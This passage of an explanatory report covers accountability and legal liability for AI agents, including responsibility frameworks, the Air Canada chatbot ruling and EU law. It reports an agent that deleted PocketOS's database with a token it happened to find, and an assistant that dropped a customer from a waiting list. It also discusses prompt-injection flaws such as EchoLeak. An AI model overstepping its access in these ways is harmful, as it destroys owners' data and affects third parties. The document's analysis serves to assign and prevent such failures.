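- Layers 4–7: agency, environment and execution.
- Layers 8–10: governance and accountability.

Four of the ten layers cover the agent's actions and surroundings. CoSAI puts most of this in its application and platform layers, alongside ordinary AI software.

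The main addition is the Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can hire others to build, host and monitor the agent but remains accountable for what it does. The model also covers accountability when one agent hands work to another. If the architecture firm's reading agent passes an invoice to a paying agent, the firm can't blame the paying agent as if it were a separate party.

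In its summary of the model, the Alliance doesn't specify which of the five roles the owner holds. The architecture firm is the natural owner of the invoice agent because it gave the agent its job and its access to the bank. But if a vendor runs the same agent for hundreds of firms and can change its behaviour overnight, the firms could argue that the vendor is the owner. Naming the owner in the contract would avoid this argument after a loss.

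### Where the two models disagree

The two models differ most clearly for a highly autonomous agent, such as the one that negotiates contracts. Under CoSAI's framework, the application developer and the agent platform provider share accountability for the agent's behaviour, and the customer is accountable for its boundaries. Under the Alliance's model, one owner is accountable for everything the agent does, whatever its level of autonomy. If that owner is the customer, the Alliance's model keeps accountability for behaviour with the customer as autonomy rises, while CoSAI's framework shifts it to the developer and platform provider.

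CoSAI's approach puts pressure on the companies that can change the agent. A customer that is responsible for software it can't inspect can do little to make it safer except use it less. The Alliance's approach is simpler for outsiders. A supplier with a bad contract would know whom to contact without finding out who wrote the guardrails, and a customer couldn't escape accountability by buying a more autonomous product. Singapore's framework treats deployers in much the same way.

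Naming a single owner, as the Alliance does, fits CoSAI's one-party rule better than CoSAI's own treatment of L4 and L5 does. The main weakness of the Alliance's approach is that the owner may have to answer for faults it cannot find. For example, a firm that used Copilot in early 2025 would have been accountable for a leak that only Microsoft could have prevented.

A company could combine the two models. The owner would answer to people outside the arrangement, then use CoSAI's components to work out which supplier had failed. This depends on contracts that give the owner a claim against that supplier, because CoSAI leaves consequences and liability to contracts and the law. Small firms can rarely negotiate such contracts.

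### The PocketOS deletion under both models

Three of the four companies in the PocketOS case are easy to place in CoSAI's framework. Anthropic is the model provider. Cursor is both the application developer and the agent platform provider, because it built the product and the software that runs the agent. PocketOS is the user and has the governance role.

Railway, which stored the database, is harder to place. CoSAI's platform provider supplies infrastructure for training, hosting or running AI models, but Railway stored an ordinary database that the agent reached through a stray token. None of the eight roles describes a company whose service an agent uses as a tool. Singapore's framework does name tool providers, and the Alliance's "cloud service provider" also fits Railway better, at least by name.

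The agent's level depends on whether PocketOS had let it run commands without approval. This is unknown, but it makes little difference here because Cursor would be accountable for the agent's behaviour at L2, L3 or L4. Accountability is shared at L4, but Cursor would hold all the roles that share it.

| What went wrong | Accountable under CoSAI's framework | Accountable under the Alliance's model, if PocketOS is the owner |
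|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Cursor for the guardrails; Anthropic for the model's weaknesses | PocketOS |
| A powerful token was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | PocketOS |
| No token was limited to managing domains | Railway, if it counts as a platform provider | PocketOS for the loss; Railway for its own controls |
| Deletion through the API took effect at once | Unclear | PocketOS for the loss; Railway for its own controls |
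| PocketOS had no recent backup it could restore itself | Not covered by the 17 components; most naturally PocketOS | PocketOS |

The two models agree only on the token in the file. CoSAI's answer is more useful to the engineers because it leads them to several separate fixes. The Alliance's is more useful to a car rental firm that has no record of a waiting customer's booking, because the firm had a contract with PocketOS and may never have heard of Railway.

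CoSAI's framework is weakest on the changes that would have helped most. It gives no clear role to the company that would have to put a delay on deletions, and its 17 components do not include a separate copy of the database.

SiliconANGLE argues that recovery may be the least developed part of accountability for agents, because restoring a database doesn't show which transactions are still valid. PocketOS probably had this problem when its original data came back, because its customers had already rebuilt their bookings by hand. Somebody presumably had to reconcile the two sets of bookings, and Railway couldn't have known which were right. SiliconANGLE would make the vendor responsible for recovering its own product and the customer responsible for deciding when it is safe to resume business.

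### What Microsoft, Google and Anthropic publish

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the AI platform, the AI application and AI usage. As in Microsoft's general cloud model, the customer's share depends on what it buys. According to a Microsoft e-book, a customer using Copilot still manages how people use the service and secures the data. A customer with a custom application on Microsoft's AI platform also has to secure the application.

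Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products like Copilot and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise. This is good advice for the architecture firm, though it also leads customers to the products Microsoft most wants to sell. Under Microsoft's responsibility model, the application layer should have a safety system that inspects content going into the prompt. Microsoft is responsible for that layer in Copilot, so by its own standard, EchoLeak was its failure.

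Google Cloud makes customers of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform responsible for securing and testing their own applications, monitoring them for incidents and complying with the law. Google also promotes "shared fate", in which it works more closely with customers while they secure their systems. Under the related shared responsibility rules, it still expects customers to identify the controls they need.

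Anthropic describes an agent as four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools and the environment where the agent runs. It trains its models to recognise prompt injection and monitors for attacks, but warns that these safeguards "are not a guarantee". It encourages customers to think carefully about an agent's tools, data, permissions and environment. It doesn't publish a table of duties, but concludes that security depends on choices by every party.

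Pik goes further and reads this as a shared responsibility model in which the customer owns three of the four components. Anthropic's post doesn't assign them that way. The reading also doesn't fit Anthropic's own products, because Anthropic supplies much of the harness for its coding agent, or the PocketOS case, where Cursor had written instructions for the agent. Pik's company sells software for securing the three components he assigns to customers.

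### Whether Amazon had published a model

CoSAI's framework states that Amazon's cloud business had "no published AI SRM" (shared responsibility model) as of May 2026. An Amazon employee helped review the framework, so Amazon had a chance to correct this statement if it was wrong.

In the narrow sense it seems to have been right. The general cloud model from AWS had nothing specific to AI in July 2026. Amazon's other documents come close without dividing the work:

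- AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of AI into five scopes, from a public chatbot to a model the customer trains itself. The scopes depend on how much of the model and data the customer owns.
- AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* lists security measures for Amazon's four scopes of agent autonomy. It was already out in December 2025, when Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, called it recent.
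- A 2026 security framework from AWS lists controls for AI that answers questions, connects to data or takes actions.

These documents set out what customers should do but include no matching list of Amazon's duties. CoSAI's table does list provider duties, although the list is flawed. Amazon's four scopes, however, separate agents that a person starts from agents that start themselves, a distinction that CoSAI's levels tend to blur.

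The note could still wrongly suggest that Amazon had taken no position on AI. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the general cloud model to Amazon's agent platform, and a page on prompt injection explicitly assigns responsibility for that risk. It is unclear whether both pages were online when CoSAI wrote the note.

A published division of duties can also change quickly. In 2026 Securosis, a security research firm, criticised AWS for adding a data-retention setting to Bedrock without warning. A single request could switch it on for a whole account, and Anthropic would then receive the prompts and outputs from certain models and keep them for 30 days. Securosis accepted that configuration is the customer's job, but objected that someone with the right key could change the setting before the customer's security team had heard of it.

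### Prompt injection as somebody else's problem

AWS's *Prompt injection security* states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection in applications on Amazon Bedrock "lies with the customer". It compares the problem to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database and the customer has to write secure code.

The comparison with SQL injection holds for access, because the customer decides what its application can reach and can keep a deceived model away from payroll data. But AWS also recommends parameterised queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection, and these can't solve the problem inside a language model, which can't separate commands from data as a database can. Customers are therefore responsible for a weakness that they can contain but can't remove. AWS acknowledges in its scoping matrix that foundation models "have no concept of access control" for the data in a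 prompt.

Amazon does sell customers tools for containing it. Its 2026 framework follows one planted instruction through ten stages of defence, from checking who the user is to monitoring for unusual activity afterwards. Nearly all of the defences are Amazon services that customers have to choose and set up.

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, describes how vendors responded when researchers at the writer's company reported flaws in several AI tools. The flaws let outsiders steal data or tamper with an assistant's memory. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws weren't their problem and treated prompt injection as outside the scope of their security programmes. The piece doesn't name the vendors or give the number of reports, so readers can't check how common this reply is, and the writer's company benefits when vendors take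 such reports seriously.

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak is a counterexample. The type of product may explain some of the difference. A Bedrock customer writes its own application and can restrict what the model reads, so Amazon has a reasonable case for giving the customer most of the work. A Copilot customer has much less control. A vendor that sells a finished agent and calls prompt injection out of scope is refusing a duty that both Microsoft's model and CoSAI's table of prompts assign to the application's builder.

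Before signing with a vendor, the architecture firm could describe EchoLeak and ask for a written answer on whether the vendor's security programme would accept a report of a similar flaw.

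## Legal liability: the Air Canada chatbot ruling and European law

Contracts and laws decide who pays when an AI product causes a loss, regardless of any voluntary responsibility model. One much-discussed ruling concerns an Air Canada chatbot that gave a bereaved customer wrong information about a refund.

### What the Air Canada chatbot got wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website which stated that the policy did not apply once the trip was over.

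Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. Moffatt then took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

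Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another, so they didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

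Rivers awarded damages of C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Interest and the tribunal's fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each.

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today pointed out that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and the law academic Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms it didn't submit and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that put a clear warning beside each answer might do better.

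It isn't known whether the chatbot used a language model, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ruling's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, which if anything makes it more useful.

### When the system acts

An agent can cause a loss without anyone believing what it says. If Air Canada's chatbot had been an agent with access to the payment system and had sent Moffatt the $650.88 itself, the airline would have been the one seeking repayment. The dispute would then have been mainly about whether the airline had authorised the payment and whether Moffatt should have realised it was a mistake, rather than about reliance on a false statement.

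An agent's actions can also affect people who have never dealt with it. The assistant that rearranged a gym's bookings in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list. In Moffatt's case, the airline owed a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with a customer. The customer on the waiting list had a relationship with the gym but not with the assistant's user or vendor. That customer would have found it harder to show that the user or vendor owed a duty of care, and simpler to complain to the gym.

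Rivers's main point does apply to agents, since a company that is responsible for what its chatbot says will struggle to deny responsibility for the payments its agent makes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's analysis (Sookman, 2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had concentrated on pre-programmed tools. It is harder to say who was careless when an agent makes a mistake, because nobody wrote the rule that produced it, whereas the company or its supplier wrote the rules for a pre-programmed tool. A court might look at what the company did beforehand, such as whether it tested the agent and limited its access. The voluntary guidance from the six cyber-security agencies could then serve as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

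Moffatt sued Air Canada, which used the chatbot, rather than the company that built it. US regulators likewise pursued Rite Aid rather than its face-matching vendors. People who suffer a loss usually pursue the organisation they dealt with, which then has to recover what it can from its suppliers.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance, and authorities can fine companies that neglect them. A company that breaks the Act doesn't automatically owe compensation to anyone harmed as a result.

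The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For the architecture firm's invoice agent, the vendor is the provider and the firm, its customer, is the deployer. The model maker has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

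The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". An agent's autonomy and use of tools can, however, help determine whether the underlying model poses "systemic risk". If it does, the model's maker has to manage risks that include those from its use in agents.

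Most of the detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems:

| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess and reduce them throughout the system's life | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to do so |
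| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Proof | Document the design and tests, and show an authority on request that the system complies | Cooperate with the authority |

Dividing these duties between the provider and the deployer is sensible, because only the provider can build in a log and only the deployer can ensure that someone competent is watching.

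Other systems are subject to much lighter rules. Since August 2026, a provider whose agent is meant to deal with people has had to make it clear to them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier, the supplier's staff should be able to tell that it is AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxed deployers' duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. The architecture firm no longer has to ensure that its bookkeeper knows enough about AI, but it must take steps to help her learn.

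### How a customer becomes a provider

A customer can acquire a provider's duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the rule, gives three ways in which this can happen:

- A company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency might sell another firm's applicant-ranking agent under its own brand, for example. The two companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
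- A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk. A bank might rebuild the part of a credit-scoring system that decides how much weight to give a missed payment.
- A company changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The architecture firm might use a general office agent to rank applicants for a job.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help its successor. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Without this help, the architecture firm could not realistically document a system that another company had built on a third company's model.

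However, an original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor that includes such a statement could leave the architecture firm with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to meet them. This exception is fair to vendors, who can't prepare for every use a customer might invent, but it means the firm's safest course is not to use the agent for hiring.

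The EU AI Act also places obligations on suppliers of parts. The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open source.

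This rule covers tool suppliers, who have no clear role in CoSAI's model. The provider of a high-risk system that uses a storage service like Railway's could insist on being told that deletions take effect at once. But the rule depends on someone having chosen the tool. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reached Railway with a token it happened to find, and an agreement between Cursor and Railway would have covered that only if they had foreseen it.

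### Whether an all-purpose agent is high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. Any other system can be high-risk only if its purpose is on a fixed list in Annex III of the Act. The list covers uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

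Paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that can empty the architecture firm's bank account isn't classified as high-risk. Software that only ranks job applicants generally is, even if it can't send an email. Berkeley's profile and CoSAI's framework grade agents mainly by how much they do on their own, but the Act classifies them by what they are for. The Act is meant mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a wrong payment between two companies rarely affects.

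A small change in the task can put an agent on the list, though. Suppose the firm asks its agent to find out whether a new client can afford a building. The task is outside the list if the client is a company, because the entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons (human beings). But it may well be on the list if the client is a couple who want a house and the agent evaluates their personal finances.

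A vendor that sells an agent "for any office task" hasn't specified a purpose, so its product is harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose. A user who chose a high-risk use could then have to take on the provider's duties.

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended and the system as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes the banned use.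 For example, a vendor that prohibits hiring decisions in its terms couldn't rely on that ban if its advertisement showed a manager using the system to sort job applications.

If the architecture firm does use an office agent to rank applicants, its position depends on how the vendor has described the product:

| How the vendor presents the agent | Provider of the high-risk system | The firm's position |
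|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no consistent limits | The vendor, from the day it puts the agent on sale | Deployer |
| For correspondence and invoices, with hiring clearly excluded in all its material | The firm, once it uses the agent for hiring | Provider, probably with no right to the vendor's documents |

The Commission's approach stops vendors from advertising an agent for everything while disclaiming responsibility for the risky uses. Read literally, though, it would make almost every general assistant high-risk, including those used only to draft emails. Vendors will probably respond by excluding the listed high-risk uses in all their material. That would be a good result if customers obeyed the exclusions, but if they didn't, the provider's duties would fall on those customers, who are the least able to carry them out.

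The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a post by a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

#### Human approval and teams of agents

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each result. In the draft, the European Commission reasons that approval doesn't change what a system is for. Human involvement can still support an exemption for systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improve something a person has already finished. A system that profiles people can't be exempt.

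Dividing the work between several agents doesn't help either. If one agent reads applications, another scores them and a third writes to the candidates, the Commission would assess all three as a single system. This is sound because agents can behave very differently in a team than they do alone. A separate function that doesn't influence the decision, such as booking a room for the interviews, can stay outside that system.

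### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which the EU published on 24 July, postponed them with nine days to spare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of prohibited practices |
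| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, which concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material; a rule on AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

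The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a company follows an official European ("harmonised") standard, the EU presumes that it complies with the matching part of the Act. A certificate under a voluntary standard doesn't create this presumption. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

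An architecture firm that used an agent to rank applicants in early December 2026 would therefore have about a year before the high-risk duties applied to it. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and personal data, already apply.

The amendments also changed who supervises agents. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, so it would normally supervise Anthropic's own coding agent. National authorities would supervise products like Cursor when they run on Anthropic's model, as well as most customers of either product. If a PocketOS-style accident in Europe raised questions under the Act, the model and the agent built on it could have different supervisors.

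### Software as a product

People harmed by a faulty product can seek compensation under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products first placed on the EU market, or first used there, from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. An agent that went on sale in 2025 would seem to come under the old rules, but if the vendor has since replaced the model and added a dozen tools, a claimant might argue that it is now a new product.

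The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance notes that the directive's introductory text treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it commercially.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it, the product's ability to keep learning, and cyber-security requirements that affect safety. All four factors apply readily to agents. A court could ask, for example, whether a vendor should have foreseen that its agent would read hostile email.

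The directive would most help someone like the patient whose AI scribe wrongly recorded that she had stopped taking her tablets. Suppose the scribe came onto the market in 2027, and she became seriously ill after another hospital changed her treatment because of the note.

- She could claim against the scribe's maker without having a contract with it. If the fault lay in a language model from another company, she could claim the full amount from either.
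- Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for invented text. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the scribe was defective.
- If the technology made proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, was likely. The maker could then try to prove otherwise.
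- The maker's liability to her would not shrink because the doctor had signed the note without spotting the error.
- A disclaimer in the hospital's contract with the maker would not limit her claim.

She would normally have three years to bring a claim, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Disclosure would help her less if everyone had already deleted the recording of the appointment.

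The AI Act should make some of these claims easier from December 2027. A court must presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems would probably count.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An agent vendor that switched to a worse model in March therefore couldn't avoid liability by proving that the January version had been safe.

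### Business losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes.

If PocketOS had been European, it could therefore have recovered nothing under the directive when an agent deleted its database, because it was a company and the data were business records. The same would have been true of its customers, the car rental firms. A person who arrived to find no car waiting would have been a natural person, but could not have recovered for a missed holiday, which is neither an injury nor damaged property.

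The wording treats objects and data differently. A laptop used for both work and family photographs is covered, because its use isn't exclusively professional. A folder of files used for both may not be covered, because the exclusion for data doesn't contain the word "exclusively". If an agent wiped the folder during a backup, the owner might have to show which files were private.

A broader directive would have made agent vendors liable for much larger sums, since a deleted database can stop hundreds of businesses from trading. The directive excludes such losses because companies can negotiate contracts and buy insurance. That is reasonable for a bank, but less so for a small firm that accepts the vendor's terms by ticking a box.

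### Who pays for a false invoice

Suppose a fraudster copies a furniture supplier's invoice for €4,800, replaces the account number and emails it to the architecture firm. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays. By the time the bookkeeper notices, the money has gone and nobody can find the fraudster.

The supplier hasn't been paid and is normally still entitled to its €4,800. It has no reason to care whether a person or an agent made the mistake. If the firm replied that its software was responsible, it would be making much the same argument as Air Canada did, and would probably lose too.

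#### Contract

The firm's most obvious claim is against the agent's vendor, but the firm would first have to identify a promise that the vendor broke. The claim would be strong if the vendor had promised that the agent would never pay an unconfirmed account. But if the contract said only that the agent helps to process invoices, may make mistakes and needs human review, the vendor could reply that it had delivered what it sold.

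Even a firm with a good claim may recover little, because business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the agent costs €60 a month, such a cap would limit the firm's recovery to €240 after four months and €720, or 15% of its loss, after a full year. Contracts also often exclude "indirect" losses, and the two sides could disagree about whether a payment to a fraudster is one.

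Many European legal systems won't enforce a liability cap for deliberate wrongdoing, some extend this to gross negligence, and some let courts strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses. These rules would help the firm only if the vendor's conduct was worse than an ordinary mistake.

A vendor that charges €60 a month can't insure every payment its customers make. Without a liability cap, it would have to charge much more or refuse to connect the agent to a bank. But the cap doesn't depend on how much the agent can spend. A firm can limit its exposure more cheaply by giving the agent a separate account that never holds more than, say, €2,000.

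#### Negligence

The firm could also argue that the vendor was careless because it did not make the agent stop when it found a changed bank account. Evidence that the vendor had never tested the agent on altered invoices would support this claim.

If the firm had turned off payment approval or skipped the phone call to the supplier, the vendor would argue that the firm had been careless too. A court might find the vendor 60% to blame, which would reduce the claim to €2,880. If the contract's cap also covered negligence, as such caps often do, the firm would still get at most €720.

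A claim against the model maker would avoid the vendor's liability cap if the firm had no contract with the maker, but it would be harder to win. Several European legal systems are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties without a contract. The model maker could also argue that it had warned the vendor about prompt injection and had no control over what the agent could access. The fraudster here didn't need prompt injection, since the invoice contained only a false account number.

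#### Product liability

The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help. The firm isn't a natural person, and the loss isn't a type that the directive covers.

An architect who worked alone without a company would be a natural person, but would still have lost only money. The same would probably be true of a private customer whose personal agent paid a false bill for a new kitchen. Money sent to the wrong account is hardly "damage to, or destruction of" property. The directive therefore gives consumers strong rights if an agent injures them or deletes their photographs, but apparently none if it pays their savings to a stranger. For that loss, consumers would have to rely on contract, consumer law or the rules on bank payments.

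| Legal route | Main obstacle | Likely recovery, if the cap applies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the vendor | No clear promise; the cap | €0 to €720 |
| Negligence by the vendor | The firm's own carelessness; the cap | €0 to €720 |
| Negligence by the model maker | Purely financial loss; no contract | Probably nothing |
| Product liability | The firm is a company and lost only money | Nothing |

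The firm would bear at least €4,080 of the loss in this example, and probably all of it, because few people would go to court for €720.

#### Insurance

The firm's only remaining way to recover the money would be its own insurance, and that would depend on the policy's wording. A policy against fraud might cover a transfer made by an employee who was tricked, but not one made by a program that was tricked. An exclusion for any loss "connected with" artificial intelligence would rule out cover for this payment, even though a fraudster caused it. A narrower exclusion, for errors in an AI system's output, would be open to dispute because the agent had read the account number on the invoice correctly.

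The firm should therefore describe the agent to its insurer before connecting it to the bank, and ask in writing whether the policy covers a payment the agent makes to a fraudster. The insurer may require the firm to confirm every new account by telephone as a condition of cover.
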